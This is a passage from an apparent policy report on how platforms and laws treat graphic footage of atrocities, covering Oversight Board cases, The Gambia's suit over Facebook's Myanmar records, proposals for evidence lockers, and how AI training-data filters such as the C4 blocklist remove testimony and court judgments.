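Footage of an attack in progress is more contentious. After gunmen attacked a Moscow concert venue in March 2024, Meta removed posts showing the moment of the attack. It told the Oversight Board that quick removal reduces the risk of copycat attacks and disrupts the spread of the attackers' propaganda. It also acknowledged that it rarely grants allowances for video of violent events. The Board found fears of radicalisation unsubstantiated in these cases. It asked Meta to allow third-party footage of such attacks when shared to report news, condemn the attack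 or raise awareness, provided the victims were not identifiable. Meta says in *Footage of Terrorist Attack in Moscow Bundle* that it is still assessing whether this is feasible.

A case from Syria shows how an allowance can come too late. In late 2024, two Facebook users shared speeches by leaders of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the rebel group then advancing on Damascus. Meta treated HTS as a terrorist organisation and removed both posts within about 15 minutes. HTS took Damascus the day after the second post. The following October, the Oversight Board ruled in *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025) that Meta should have granted a scaled allowance, because civilians needed to know what the advancing fighters were saying. Meta told the board that it had granted no newsworthiness allowances in the months before the government fell.

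A minority of the board disagreed, arguing that the posts passed on orders to kill without commentary and gave civilians little information they could use to stay safe. The board split after months of study, so moderators with far less time could easily disagree too. Meta agreed in *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025) to restore the posts, about ten months after removing them. It said it would look into adding more flexible rules for crises, but declined to formally study how its ban affects civilians.

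In April 2026, the Oversight Board published a decision on four more removals, from Mexico, Ukraine and Brazil. Meta had reversed all four after the board selected them. One of the removed posts was a Ukrainian news organisation's video about a soldier who had crawled for five days to reach his own side after captors cut his throat. Meta bans videos of throat-slitting but allows still images behind a warning screen, and it decided that the picture of the wound counted as a still image. In another case, it decided that the injuries weren't visible because the picture darkened as they came into view. Reviewers evidently struggle to apply even the basic rule consistently, before they consider an exception. Meta's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) calls the removals errors and promises no further action.

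In its September 2026 decision on the hospital and morgue videos from Iran, the Oversight Board said such footage is most useful in the hours and days after an event, so restoring it later can't undo all the damage of removing it. The Board thought newer AI models might get better at recognising when people share violent footage to raise awareness, but wanted Meta to publish data on whether they do.

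These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the board chooses which appeals to hear and often picks those where the decision looks wrong or difficult. Meta follows the board's rulings on individual posts, as it must, but it is free to reject the board's recommendations and has kept the rule that caused many of the removals.

### Warning screens

Nearly all the graphic videos that the board allowed went back up behind a warning screen, which covers the picture until the viewer chooses to see it. Meta also hides the most disturbing posts from anyone under 18. These restrictions give reviewers an option between deleting a video and showing it to everyone. Warning screens also work at scale, because software can add the same screen to every copy it recognises.

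A video behind a warning screen remains available to investigators, but fewer people see it. Groups that document human rights abuses told the Oversight Board that these screens help protect viewers from trauma, though some said the screens reduced the reach of their posts. Meta can reduce a video's reach further by not recommending it. The board objected when Meta did this to the Al-Shifa video, PBS reported.

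A warning screen does less to protect the people in the footage, because anyone who clicks through can still see them. In the Armenian case, the captives' faces stayed visible behind the screen. Blurring their faces would have protected the captives better, but it could have made it harder for relatives to learn that a missing soldier was alive.

### YouTube's documentary exception

YouTube's documentary exception is a standing rule, so reviewers can apply it routinely. According to YouTube, reviewers first decide whether a video breaks a rule, then look for context that would justify keeping it. The context can be basic facts, such as who appears in the video and where it was filmed, or a clear condemnation of what it shows. Security footage of a violent robbery is more likely to stay up if the video explains when and why it happened, and less likely if the uploader adds a laughing emoji.

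YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* also specifies where the context must appear. For graphic violence, it must be in the picture or sound, partly because other websites can embed a video without its description. However, under a looser provision for footage of war zones and humanitarian crises, context in the title or description may be enough. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about a silent airstrike video that has a detailed description.

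YouTube says in *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content* (2020) that it doesn't favour particular speakers or automatically exempt news broadcasts when it applies the exception. A documentary about the Second World War can include speeches by Nazi leaders if it provides historical context and doesn't promote their views.

In practice, requiring context favours people who can edit. A film-maker can add narration in a studio, but a witness under fire may have no chance to explain anything, and recording their voice could help the authorities identify them. The witness could add text later, but would also need to keep the unedited original for investigators.

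Explaining a video's purpose afterwards may not help, as the BBC's failed appeal over its Ukrainian test videos suggests. Under YouTube's rules, an explanation given in an appeal doesn't count as context in the video.

The exception is weakest for footage filmed by perpetrators. In 2020, YouTube said it banned such footage of deadly violence regardless of context. Its current guidance is slightly softer and lists this footage among material that may not qualify for an exception, along with unmodified copies of videos made by violent terrorist or criminal groups. YouTube has good reason to be strict, because some killers film their attacks so that others will watch them. But perpetrators' footage can also identify a killer most clearly, and it made up much of the evidence against the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli and the Sudanese commander known as Abu Lulu.

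YouTube has recently widened the exception. *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025) reports that the company added public-interest material to several policies, with examples such as parliamentary proceedings and campaign speeches. Those examples mostly help politicians, though YouTube's guidance now also mentions graphic footage from active war zones. Storyboard18's *YouTube loosens content moderation rules, citing 'public interest'* reports that YouTube tells moderators to escalate a video instead of deleting it when the value of free expression may outweigh the harm. A spokesperson said these exceptions affect only a small percentage of videos. YouTube doesn't appear to publish a count.

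### TikTok and X

TikTok also makes public-interest exceptions, including for documentary and educational material. It can hide graphic footage from minors or keep it out of the main recommendation feed. X lets users post some graphic media if they label it and don't display it prominently, but bans excessive gore.

X's separate public-interest exception is mainly for people in power. When Twitter, as X was then called, announced it in 2019, only verified government officials and political candidates with more than 100,000 followers could qualify, which excluded ordinary witnesses. Neither TikTok nor X appears to publish enough data to show how often its exceptions protect footage of atrocities.

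### Exceptions in law

Article 1(3) of the EU's terrorist content regulation exempts material shared for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to prevent or counter terrorism. It also protects controversial views in public debate. Whoever assesses the material must establish its true purpose, so a lecturer can show a propaganda video that a supporter of the group can't lawfully promote. Documenting human rights abuses isn't on the list, so a witness would have to argue that their post was journalism, research or an effort to counter terrorism.

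The exemption is hard to reconcile with the regulation's one-hour deadline for removal orders, which leaves a platform little time to investigate why someone posted a video. The platform can challenge the order afterwards, and it must preserve what it removes, so some mistakes are reversible. Article 1(3) also doesn't stop platforms from deleting lawful footage under their own rules.

In February 2024, the European Commission reported that six member states had issued at least 349 removal orders by the end of 2023. That is far fewer than the millions of items platforms remove under their own rules. There appears to be no count of how often Article 1(3) has protected a video, either because an authority decided not to issue an order or because a court cancelled one.

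Germany has had a legal exception for much longer. Section 86 of its Criminal Code bans the propaganda of unconstitutional organisations, and section 86a bans their symbols, including the swastika. A "social adequacy" clause exempts uses that serve civic education, art, science, research, teaching, reporting on current or historical events, or similar purposes. This lets museums, films and history books show Nazi symbols.

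For years, video games didn't benefit from the social adequacy clause in Germany's ban on Nazi symbols. After a Frankfurt court ruled in 1998 that games could not contain the symbols, the industry's rating body, the USK, refused to rate games that did. Publishers removed the symbols and sometimes other historical content. For the German version of *Wolfenstein II* in 2017, the publisher renamed Hitler, removed his moustache and cut references to the persecution of Jews. In August 2018, without any change in the law, the USK announced that it would consider the clause for each game. *Through the Darkest of Times*, in which the player leads a resistance group in Nazi Berlin, was one of the early games to benefit.

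The German arrangement suits games because few come out each week and publishers can wait for a decision before release, but a witness posting a video can't wait. Courts have also disagreed about easy cases. In 2006, a Stuttgart court convicted a mail-order seller whose goods showed swastikas crossed out or smashed. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the conviction the next year because the goods clearly opposed Nazism. A platform that feared prosecution might have removed such pictures in the meantime.

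Australia passed its law on abhorrent violent material in April 2019, weeks after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. A company commits an offence if it fails to remove such material quickly. The law covers recordings of murder, terrorism, torture, rape and violent kidnapping, but only if a perpetrator or accomplice made them. It does not cover a bystander's video, so it distinguishes between witnesses and attackers better than a general ban on gore would.

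The law also has defences for court proceedings, law enforcement, historical and other research, art, and efforts to change the law. Its defence for news reports applies only if the report is in the public interest and comes from someone working as a professional journalist. A citizen who reposts a killer's video to expose him would need another defence. A company can use a defence only after risking prosecution, and large fines give it a strong reason to delete the video first. No reported judgment appears to have applied these defences, so it is unclear how broadly a court would read them.

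### Google's policy for generative AI

Google, which owns YouTube, has extended a version of the documentary exception to generative AI. Its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans people from using its models to promote violence or violent extremism, but Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or when the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

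The exception in Google's policy on the use of its AI models differs from YouTube's, which can preserve a recording of a real event. An AI-generated picture of a massacre isn't a record of anything, even if its purpose is educational, but a model's accurate written account of a real massacre can have documentary value. The policy doesn't cover which documents Google filters out before training. Google doesn't appear to publish figures on how often it makes exceptions.

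### How the arrangements score

The table applies the four tests to the arrangements documented in enough detail to judge. The scores for Meta are based on its counts and the board's cases. The scores for YouTube and the laws are based more on how the rules work, because there is very little data on their use.

| Arrangement | Scale | Speed | Consistency | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's allowance for a single post | Fails: 38 in the latest year | Poor: two days at best, five weeks in Sudan | Poor: broad discretion | Poor: open to all, but politicians receive a large share |
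| Meta's scaled allowance | Good once granted, but only six in the latest year | Poor: none before Assad's government fell | Good once granted | Good once granted |
| Meta's warning screens | Good | Mixed: automatic, but a month late in the Armenian case | Mixed | Good, with reduced reach |
| YouTube's documentary exception | Fairly good | Unknown overall; poor in the BBC's test | Mixed: published examples, conflicting wording | Mixed: favours people who can edit |
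| EU, Article 1(3) | Untested | Poor under a one-hour order | Untested | Fairly good on paper |
| Germany's social adequacy clause | Good for games, poor for posts | Good for games, poor for posts | Mixed | Mixed: open to all, but the user risks prosecution |
| Australia's defences | Untested | Poor: they apply only after a charge | Untested | Poor for news, better for research |

Scaled allowances work best once Meta has granted them, because reviewers no longer need to judge each post separately. They suit a phrase or a widely shared video but would do little for an unknown witness's new recording, which no reviewer has seen. A standing exception like YouTube's is more promising for that witness, if a plain written description is enough to qualify.

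## Can material be hidden from the public and still be kept for courts and historians?

A platform can hide a video from the public, keep the original file with its account data, and give access only to people with a recognised need, such as war crimes investigators. A wrong removal then does less damage because the evidence still exists. Sealed storage doesn't help a family searching for a missing relative, so it can't replace exceptions that keep some videos online. But it can hold material that shouldn't qualify for an exception, such as the perpetrators' own propaganda.

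Myanmar is the most complete test so far. Facebook removed the army's propaganda but kept copies. A foreign state sued to see them for a genocide case, which ended in a judgment on 19 November 2026.

### What Facebook removed in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State. At least 10,000 people died, according to the online guide *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh, and the attacks partly or wholly destroyed about 392 villages.

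The campaign against the Rohingya also ran on Facebook. NWA Online's *Judge to Facebook* describes groups that used fake accounts and news pages to portray the Rohingya as terrorists and illegal immigrants. Some soldiers posted openly. *Myanmar’s Rohingya People Called ‘Muslim Dogs’ Before Attacks, ICJ Hears* (Johnson, 2026) describes a video from August 2017 in which a soldier says his side has brought guns and bullets to clear the villages "where those animals live".

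A year later, Facebook took down pages and accounts linked to the military, including the page of its commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. Leaving them up would have been dangerous, but the posts were also a record of what the army told the public about the people its troops were attacking. Facebook preserved the material it removed.

Victims' footage was less secure. Platforms removed graphic videos of the atrocities under their content rules, according to *The truth cannot be erased* (2026), an article by WITNESS, a nonprofit that helps people document abuses on video. Much of the surviving footage was on the phones of people fleeing.

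### The Gambia's suit against Facebook

In November 2019, The Gambia brought a case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states. Proving genocide requires showing an intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part, which officials rarely announce. The Gambia thought the army's deleted posts and messages might contain evidence of it.

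In 2020, The Gambia went to a US federal court under section 1782, a US statute that lets judges order companies in the country to supply evidence for foreign and international proceedings. It asked for 12 categories of material from pages and accounts linked to Myanmar officials, and for records of how Facebook had concluded that some of the accounts were working together deceptively. Facebook agreed to hand over part of this but argued that the Stored Communications Act barred it from disclosing private material (Boasberg, 2021, *Application Pursuant to 28 U.S.C. 1782 et al v. Facebook, Inc*).

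That law, passed in 1986, generally forbids service providers from revealing the contents of their users' communications. It protects communications in "electronic storage", which includes copies that a provider keeps as backups. The dispute was over whether a message is still in electronic storage after the company deletes it from the platform but keeps a copy.

In September 2021, Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui ordered Facebook to release much of the material. The American Society of International Law quotes his warning that locking the content away would mean "throwing away the opportunity to understand how disinformation begat genocide". He also thought the law badly needed updating.

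Facebook objected that, on this reading, anyone whose account it deactivated for any reason would lose the law's protection. The objection is strong because governments and their supporters can get a dissident's account closed by filing false complaints, and Faruqui's rule might then have exposed the dissident's private messages.

District judge James Boasberg sided with Facebook that December. He concluded that the company's copies of deleted private pages and communications were in electronic storage after all, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2021). The Gambia then argued that US law didn't cover the people who had posted the content, but Boasberg found this "unpersuasive" and refused to overturn his ruling (Grande, 2022, *Facebook Again Ducks Gambia's Bid To Access Deleted Posts*).

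Facebook had therefore preserved private messages that it could not legally give to a state suing over genocide, and the same ban would have applied to a more cooperative company.

### What reached the UN's investigators

The UN has a body for collecting evidence of crimes in Myanmar, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM). It began work in August 2019, a year after Facebook's main removals, so it depended on copies that others had saved. Facebook gave it some information directly, and the IIMM later wrote a report on anti-Rohingya hate speech on the platform.

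The report traced connections between pages partly through shared administrators and internet addresses that the military used. Matthew Smith, who heads the rights group Fortify Rights and was part of The Gambia's delegation, made a similar point in TRT World's *'Most comprehensive genocide case ever'* (2026). He said the evidence showed the army posting from military institutions, laptops and accounts. The platform's logs can show this but a screenshot of a page can't, so a company's sealed copy may be more useful to a court than anything an outsider could have saved.

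The IIMM's *ICJ* web page lists what the mechanism supplied for the case: nine analytical reports, 40 witness statements, notes of meetings with two military defectors and an affidavit by its head. This was a small part of its collection. Because both parties, including Myanmar, received the same material, the IIMM shared information only if the people who had provided it agreed and its own assessment found that sharing would put nobody at risk. It blacked out identifying details where necessary.

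### The judgment of 19 November 2026

By nine votes to six, the ICJ found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, the first time it had held a state responsible for committing genocide. In 2007 it found that genocide had taken place at Srebrenica, in Bosnia, but held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent and punish it. The judges in that case could draw on the findings of an international criminal tribunal. Before the Myanmar ruling, Adnan (2026) pointed out in *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* that the Rohingya case had no such findings. The judges had to rely more heavily on witnesses, documents and UN investigations.

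Myanmar challenged those investigations at the hearings in January 2026. Its lawyers said a report deserves no extra weight just because the UN produced it, and that judges should look at its sources, method, quality and access to the facts. They also argued that the court couldn't rely on an earlier UN fact-finding mission at all, because the mission had used a lower standard of proof, and pointed to how few of the IIMM's witness statements The Gambia had produced. Adnan replied that accepting this last argument would reward obstruction. Investigators often lack evidence because the accused state has kept them out.

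The court gave "considerable" weight to the witness statements the IIMM had collected and to six of its reports. According to the IIMM, the court did so because of the demanding method behind them. That standard is close to the test Myanmar had proposed, but the IIMM met it. An archive therefore benefits less from UN affiliation than from a careful account of how each item was collected and checked.

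As supporting evidence, the court examined what it called the Facebook military network, 43 pages that the army ran or had links to. Solomon (2026) reports in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* that 36 of the pages published more than 10,000 items of hate speech between July and December 2017, and that the commander-in-chief's office had about 2.9 million followers. The judges treated the campaign as circumstantial evidence of genocidal intent. They found that the campaign and a history of discriminatory laws had together created an atmosphere "conducive to the violence".

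The same posts did not prove a separate charge that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited genocide, which the court rejected by 14 votes to one. The posts encouraged hatred and violence, but the judges weren't satisfied that the people who wrote them specifically intended to destroy the Rohingya or had directly called for genocide.

The private messages might have helped establish intent, since people can be franker in private, but they might have contained nothing useful. The court was also divided over intent on the main charge. The six dissenting judges had no doubt that the army had committed serious abuses, but they thought forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain its conduct. The Gambia won without the messages, but if two of the nine judges in the majority had voted the other way, it would have lost, and the absence of the messages would look much more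 damaging.

The court also found that Myanmar had broken a 2020 order to preserve evidence. The government had built security bases on the sites of the killings, which the judges said materially obstructed any investigation. When a state destroys a crime scene, investigators depend far more on footage and testimony kept elsewhere.

### Why a copy without provenance may fail in court

Suppose an investigator finds a video of an execution in a chat group. Someone has cropped it, and the app has removed the metadata. The Berkeley Protocol, the UN-backed guide to online investigations, recommends checking the source, the file and the content. The source is unknown, because the person who shared the video didn't film it. The file contains little information about when the video was recorded or on what device. That leaves only the content, where analysts may be able to match a hillside to a satellite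 image and work out the hour from the shadows.

That could establish where the killing took place, but not which account first posted the video, so it might not connect the video to a particular commander. It also wouldn't show what happened just before the clip begins. A defence lawyer can exploit each of these gaps, and the prosecutor may have no witness to fill them. Such data helped in the case against the Syrian rebel Haisam Omar Sakhanh, who was convicted after the exact posting times helped to disprove his claim about a trial.

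International courts seldom reject such a copy outright. ICC judges usually admit evidence and decide later how much weight it deserves, while some national courts are stricter about what they admit. Opinio Juris' *Digital Evidence Before the ICC* (2025) examines how ICC judges treated Facebook material and phone records in the case of two militia leaders from the Central African Republic. The judges found that both had low probative value, but held that phone companies' records can generally be presumed reliable, partly because automated systems produce them in the ordinary course of business. A platform's upload logs are produced in a similar way, so they are worth preserving along with the video.

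An archive following the protocol should also keep files usable. A video can still match its original hash in 2050 but be unusable because no software can open it or nobody recorded what dialect the men in it were speaking.

### Archives outside the platforms

Some groups preserve material themselves instead of waiting for platforms to do it. In 2018, WITNESS and Rohingya Vision, a Rohingya media organisation, founded the Rohingya Genocide Archive, which has collected more than 600 videos from vetted sources. Archivists download each file with its metadata, compute a hash and write a catalogue entry recording where it came from. Rohingya staff bring knowledge of the language, places and local media that an outsider might need months to acquire. The founders gave documentation from the archive to the IIMM in 2020. It is hard to say how much this contributed to the judgment, because the court's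 published findings don't trace each conclusion to a particular video.

Mnemonic, the organisation behind the Syrian Archive, works on a much larger scale. After the Russian invasion of 2022, it set up a Ukrainian Archive, which holds more than a million sources according to ORF's *Ukrainian Archive* (2026). Staff can't examine everything closely when it comes in because they save so much so quickly. The Rohingya archive's smaller collection is easier to vet and describe. Both approaches work only if the archive saves a post before the platform removes it, and neither can recover a video that software blocked at upload.

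The eyeWitness app, from a project founded by the International Bar Association (IBA), tries to avoid this race. The free app embeds the time, date and location in footage as the user records it, then sends the footage to a secure server hosted by LexisNexis, a legal information company. Because no social media platform is involved, moderators can't remove the evidence, and lawyers can't challenge it over a gap between filming and preservation. According to the IBA's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities reaches 100,000 footage milestone*, users had recorded 100,000 items by October 2026, and four court cases in Ukraine, including civil claims in Kharkiv's commercial court, had relied on the footage.

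The app's weakness is that people must install it in advance, and someone caught in an unexpected attack will probably use the ordinary camera. Perpetrators also won't film themselves with software designed for prosecutors, so the app can't capture boastful videos like those that led to the ICC's warrant against Mahmoud al-Werfalli.

### Six months under EU law

The EU already requires platforms to preserve some of what they remove. Article 6 of its terrorist content regulation covers material that a platform took down because of an official removal order, or through the special measures that the regulation can require of platforms exposed to terrorist content. The platform must keep this material and related data, which can include account details. The law allows them to be used only to review whether the removal was right and to prevent, investigate or prosecute terrorist offences.

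The duty under Article 6 lasts six months. An authority or court can extend it, but only while a review of the removal is under way. A war crimes investigator can't use the article to get more time, and would need another legal power to stop the platform from deleting the file. The article also doesn't cover videos that a platform removes purely under its own rules, and these videos include most footage of violence.

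Myanmar shows how short six months is. A six-month limit on the pages Facebook removed in August 2018 would have run out in February 2019. The IIMM started work in August 2019, and The Gambia filed its case that November. The judgment came more than eight years after the removals.

### Proposals for evidence lockers

An evidence locker would permanently store material that platforms remove and that may document serious crimes. In 2020, Human Rights Watch urged companies, governments, archivists and others to create something similar, an independent body that would preserve such content and deal with the platforms on investigators' behalf. No body with that general role exists. The table compares the proposal with existing arrangements.

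| Arrangement | Who holds the material | Who can see it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's copies of the Myanmar pages | The company | Outsiders only as far as US law allows | The company's own choice |
| EU, Article 6 | The platform | Terrorism investigators and those reviewing the removal | In force, for six months |
| IIMM | A UN body | Courts and parties to a case, under strict conditions | In use for Myanmar only |
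| Rohingya Genocide Archive, Mnemonic | Nonprofit groups | Investigators and others the groups approve | In use |
| eyeWitness | The project, on a LexisNexis server | Lawyers, investigators and courts | In use |
| General evidence locker | An independent body | Approved investigators, and perhaps historians | Proposed |

The closest model is the US law on images of child sexual abuse. Companies that discover such images must report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse, and keep the reported material for a year. The Stored Communications Act has an exception for these reports. Congress could write a similar exception for atrocity evidence, which would remove the obstacle that stopped The Gambia without exposing the messages of everyone whose account a company closes.

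But atrocity footage is harder to identify than abuse images, which are illegal whatever the caption says. An execution video might be evidence, an old clip from another war or a scene from a film. If platforms sent only what their software recognised as evidence, the locker would lack the videos that the software already misclassifies. Sending everything would fill the locker with traffic accidents and staged fights. A workable compromise might be for platforms to hold all removed violent material for a few years and transfer an item permanently when an investigator, an archive or the uploader asks.

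Storage would be a minor cost. YouTube removed about 700,000 violent or graphic videos in the first quarter of 2020. Assuming 100 megabytes each, they would take up 70 terabytes and cost about $1,400 a month to store at a cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month. Storing ten years of removals at that rate would cost about $56,000 a month. Translators, security and the staff who decide on requests would cost more.

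Platforms could reasonably pay for an evidence locker, since they profit from hosting the footage and choose what to remove. But the locker's staff might hesitate to criticise the companies that fund it. UN member states fund the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which makes it independent of the companies but vulnerable to governments' budget cuts. A fixed levy on large platforms, collected by a public authority and paid to an independent board, would give the companies less influence over the locker than if they funded it directly.

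### Who could misuse the store

Victims have the strongest reason to object to keeping this material. The IIMM can ask a witness for consent, but nobody can ask a man who died on camera, and survivors of sexual violence may want every copy destroyed. Sealing a video is much kinder to them than leaving it online, though strangers will still watch it. A locker could let survivors and relatives ask for tighter restrictions, and could show investigators a written description before they open the file. Deleting the file whenever a relative asked would be riskier, because the killers could pressure the family into asking.

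A store of this kind would also attract hackers, because it would hold the faces of witnesses and the account details of people who had filmed soldiers. Even the ICC suffered a cyberattack in 2023 that it described as espionage. Keeping identities on a separate system from the footage would limit the damage from a single breach. Independent archives could hold copies in case one store failed, though each extra copy would give attackers another target.

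Governments may not need to break into the locker if its rules let them request material. Myanmar called its attacks on the Rohingya counter-terrorism, and a rule that opened the locker to any state investigating terrorism could have let its army obtain the names of people who filmed the attacks. The locker's board would need the power to refuse a state that is itself under suspicion, and it should publish how many requests it receives and grants. The locker's location also matters because US sanctions led YouTube to delete the channels of three Palestinian rights groups.

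Historians would probably wait longest for access. The IIMM selects material for legal proceedings and doesn't open its collection to the public. The Rohingya archive comes closer to what historians need, because its founders also intend it as a memorial. As another precedent, the UN body that keeps the Yugoslavia tribunal's records publishes what judges heard in open court and withholds confidential files. But much of a locker's contents would never appear in a trial, so its rules would need to set when researchers could see that material and who could authorize earlier access.

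## What do the filters on AI training data remove?

When a developer filters a page out of a training corpus, the model can't learn from that page. The original stays on the web, where courts and historians can still find it, and it keeps whatever evidentiary value it had.

What goes missing depends on the kind of filter, but none of the common ones tests whether an account of an atrocity is true.

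### The C4 blocklist

The best-studied blocklist comes from Shutterstock, a stock photo company, which compiled it to keep certain words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock admits in *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) that the choice of words is subjective, and gives its test as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That test is sensible for a search box, since someone who types "rap" into a photo library shouldn't see "rape" as a suggestion.

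Google's researchers then built C4, removing every page that contained any word on the list, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Their other rules were just as blunt. One dropped any page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets mostly appear in computer code.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. That version had 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, which are roughly words and punctuation marks. C4 itself has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The blocklist therefore removed 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the text, because the removed pages were longer, averaging about 1,400 tokens compared with about 430 for the rest.

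Long pages suffer more because they have more chances to contain a listed word. Let q be the probability that any one word is on the list, and n the number of words on the page. If each word is independent of the others, the probability that the page survives is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose one word in 10,000 is on the list. A 400-word news item then has a 96 percent chance of containing no listed words and so passing the filter. A 20,000-word human rights report has a 14 percent chance, and a 100,000-word judgment has almost no chance. These figures are only illustrative, because words cluster by subject, but many of the fullest accounts of atrocities are very long.

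Dodge and colleagues also sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Some pages in these other groups may still have been abusive, so the remaining 69 percent may not all have been mistakes.

The blocklist also removed 42 percent of the pages that software classed as African American English, compared with 6.2 percent of those it classed as white-aligned English. The disparity is worrying for testimony, which often preserves the way people speak. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists when building a corpus from the web.

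### A judgment and a testimony

A file on the code-sharing site GitHub, *swearWords.json*, appears to be an earlier copy of the Shutterstock list, so the version used for C4 may differ slightly. Most of its about 340 entries are sexual slang, but it also includes "rape", "rapist", "sodomy" and "genitals".

Judges can't avoid these words in a judgment on sexual violence. The statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals and of the ICC call the crime rape. In its 2001 *Kunarac* judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal defined rape by naming the parts of the body involved, including "vagina", "anus" and "penis". Even if a judgment contained no witness statements, the charge alone would be enough for C4's rule to remove the whole page.

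A Holocaust testimony is more likely to pass the filter, because "Nazi", "naked", "murder" and "corpse" aren't on the list. But the list does include "swastika" and "kike", an insult that a survivor might quote. It also includes "undressing", though not "undress", so a survivor could say "we had to undress" but couldn't mention the "undressing room", which is what historians call the room where the SS made people take off their clothes before the gas chamber.

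Small differences in grammar can also affect what the filter removes. The list includes "rape" but not "raped", so if the filter matches only whole words, it would remove "she was a victim of rape" and keep "soldiers raped her". An essay denying the Holocaust in polite language could pass the filter.

Other blocklists include even more of the vocabulary of war. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives example sentences containing words from commonly used lists. The words include "violence" and "terrorist", which are common in war reporting.

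### Lists of websites

A list of blocked sites avoids the problem with court judgments because it ignores the text of a page. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of about 4.6 million addresses blocked from the corpus for the Falcon models. About 99 percent are adult sites. The rest are for phishing, dating, gambling, file hosting and attacks on other websites. The developers chose no category for violence or hate, so the list would let through a judgment on a court's website even if it described graphic evidence.

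However, when a site is listed by mistake, the filter removes every page on it. The Falcon developers tested their list on 832 million pages, and it matched 6 million, or 0.73 percent. They inspected every address with more than 4,000 matches and found some harmless sites, including blogging platforms and pop culture news. Fewer than 100 such sites accounted for a significant portion of what the list removed. The developers took them off the list, but they would not have inspected a wrongly listed archive with only 300 pages.

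Like the C4 blocklist, lists of blocked sites were often made for another purpose. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), the developers of OSCAR, a multilingual corpus, used a list that is usually used to control internet access in schools. The list's adult section includes some social networks because their users can post adult material. A school may reasonably block a whole network, but excluding it from a corpus would also remove the posts of any witnesses who used it.

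### Seven filters on the same text

The best comparison of filters is Stranisci and Hardmeier's *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2026). They took five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents, and used software to find the people named in them. In each sample, they could match about 128,000 mentions to people in Wikidata, a public database. They then ran seven filters and counted how many of these mentions each one removed.

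| Filter | What it removes | Share of mentions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | Sentences with a listed word, often sexual | 1.6–4.2% |
| Hatebase list | Sentences with a listed word, often about race | 0.4–0.9% |
| Perspective, a Google classifier | Sentences it scores as toxic | 0.11–0.13% |
| The classifier used for Dolma, an open corpus | Sentences it labels as hate speech | 0.3–0.9% |
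| profanity-check, an open-source classifier | Sentences it scores as toxic | 0.2–0.9% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | Documents unlike Wikipedia articles | 11–17% |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | Documents unlike pages that Reddit users upvoted | 33–45% |

The ranges cover four groups, men and women of Western and postcolonial origin. Overall, all five harm filters removed women's names at a higher rate than men's, while both quality filters removed men's names at a higher rate.

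Overall, the Wikipedia-based filter removed about six times as many mentions as the Shutterstock list and more than 100 times as many as Perspective. Quality filters may therefore remove more of the historical record than harm filters do, even though nobody designed them to remove violence. They also do little to make the corpus safer, since the Wikipedia-based filter kept more than 90 percent of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged.

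But the study counted mentions of people, most of whom probably had nothing to do with atrocities, so the totals can't show which filter does more damage to the historical record. Suppose accounts of atrocities make up 1 percent of a corpus. A quality filter that removes 15 percent of the corpus evenly would remove 15 percent of those accounts. A toxicity classifier that removes only 0.5 percent of the corpus could remove half of them, if it removed nothing else.

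The two kinds of filter probably also remove different accounts of the same event. A quality filter is more likely to keep an encyclopedia-style history of a massacre than a survivor's unpolished post.

The figure for the Shutterstock list also understates the list's effect in C4. Stranisci and Hardmeier removed single sentences, while C4's rule removed whole pages, and with them 21 percent of the text. The samples come from different years and the measures differ, but a blocklist applied to whole pages can evidently remove about as much as a quality filter.

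The harm filters differ in what they remove. Profanity-check flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. The most frequent match for the Hatebase list was "slave", a word that histories of the Atlantic slave trade use often. "Married to" was also among the top five matches, so the list can also flag ordinary biographies.

In a later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students which of 500 sentences they would have removed. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of what four pretraining filters had flagged. They chose to keep 16 sentences because they were first-person testimony. The 88.5 percent figure isn't an error rate for filters in general, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. The students also judged single sentences,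 while a developer may have to decide on a whole document.

### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now reveal less about their filters than they did a few years ago. C4's filtered and unfiltered versions are both public, so outsiders could discover what the blocklist had removed. Recent reports tend to be vague, with exceptions such as those on Dolma and RefinedWeb. Google's report on its Gemma models has only a short passage on using heuristics and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content. The reports on DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and Amazon's Nova don't mention harm filtering.

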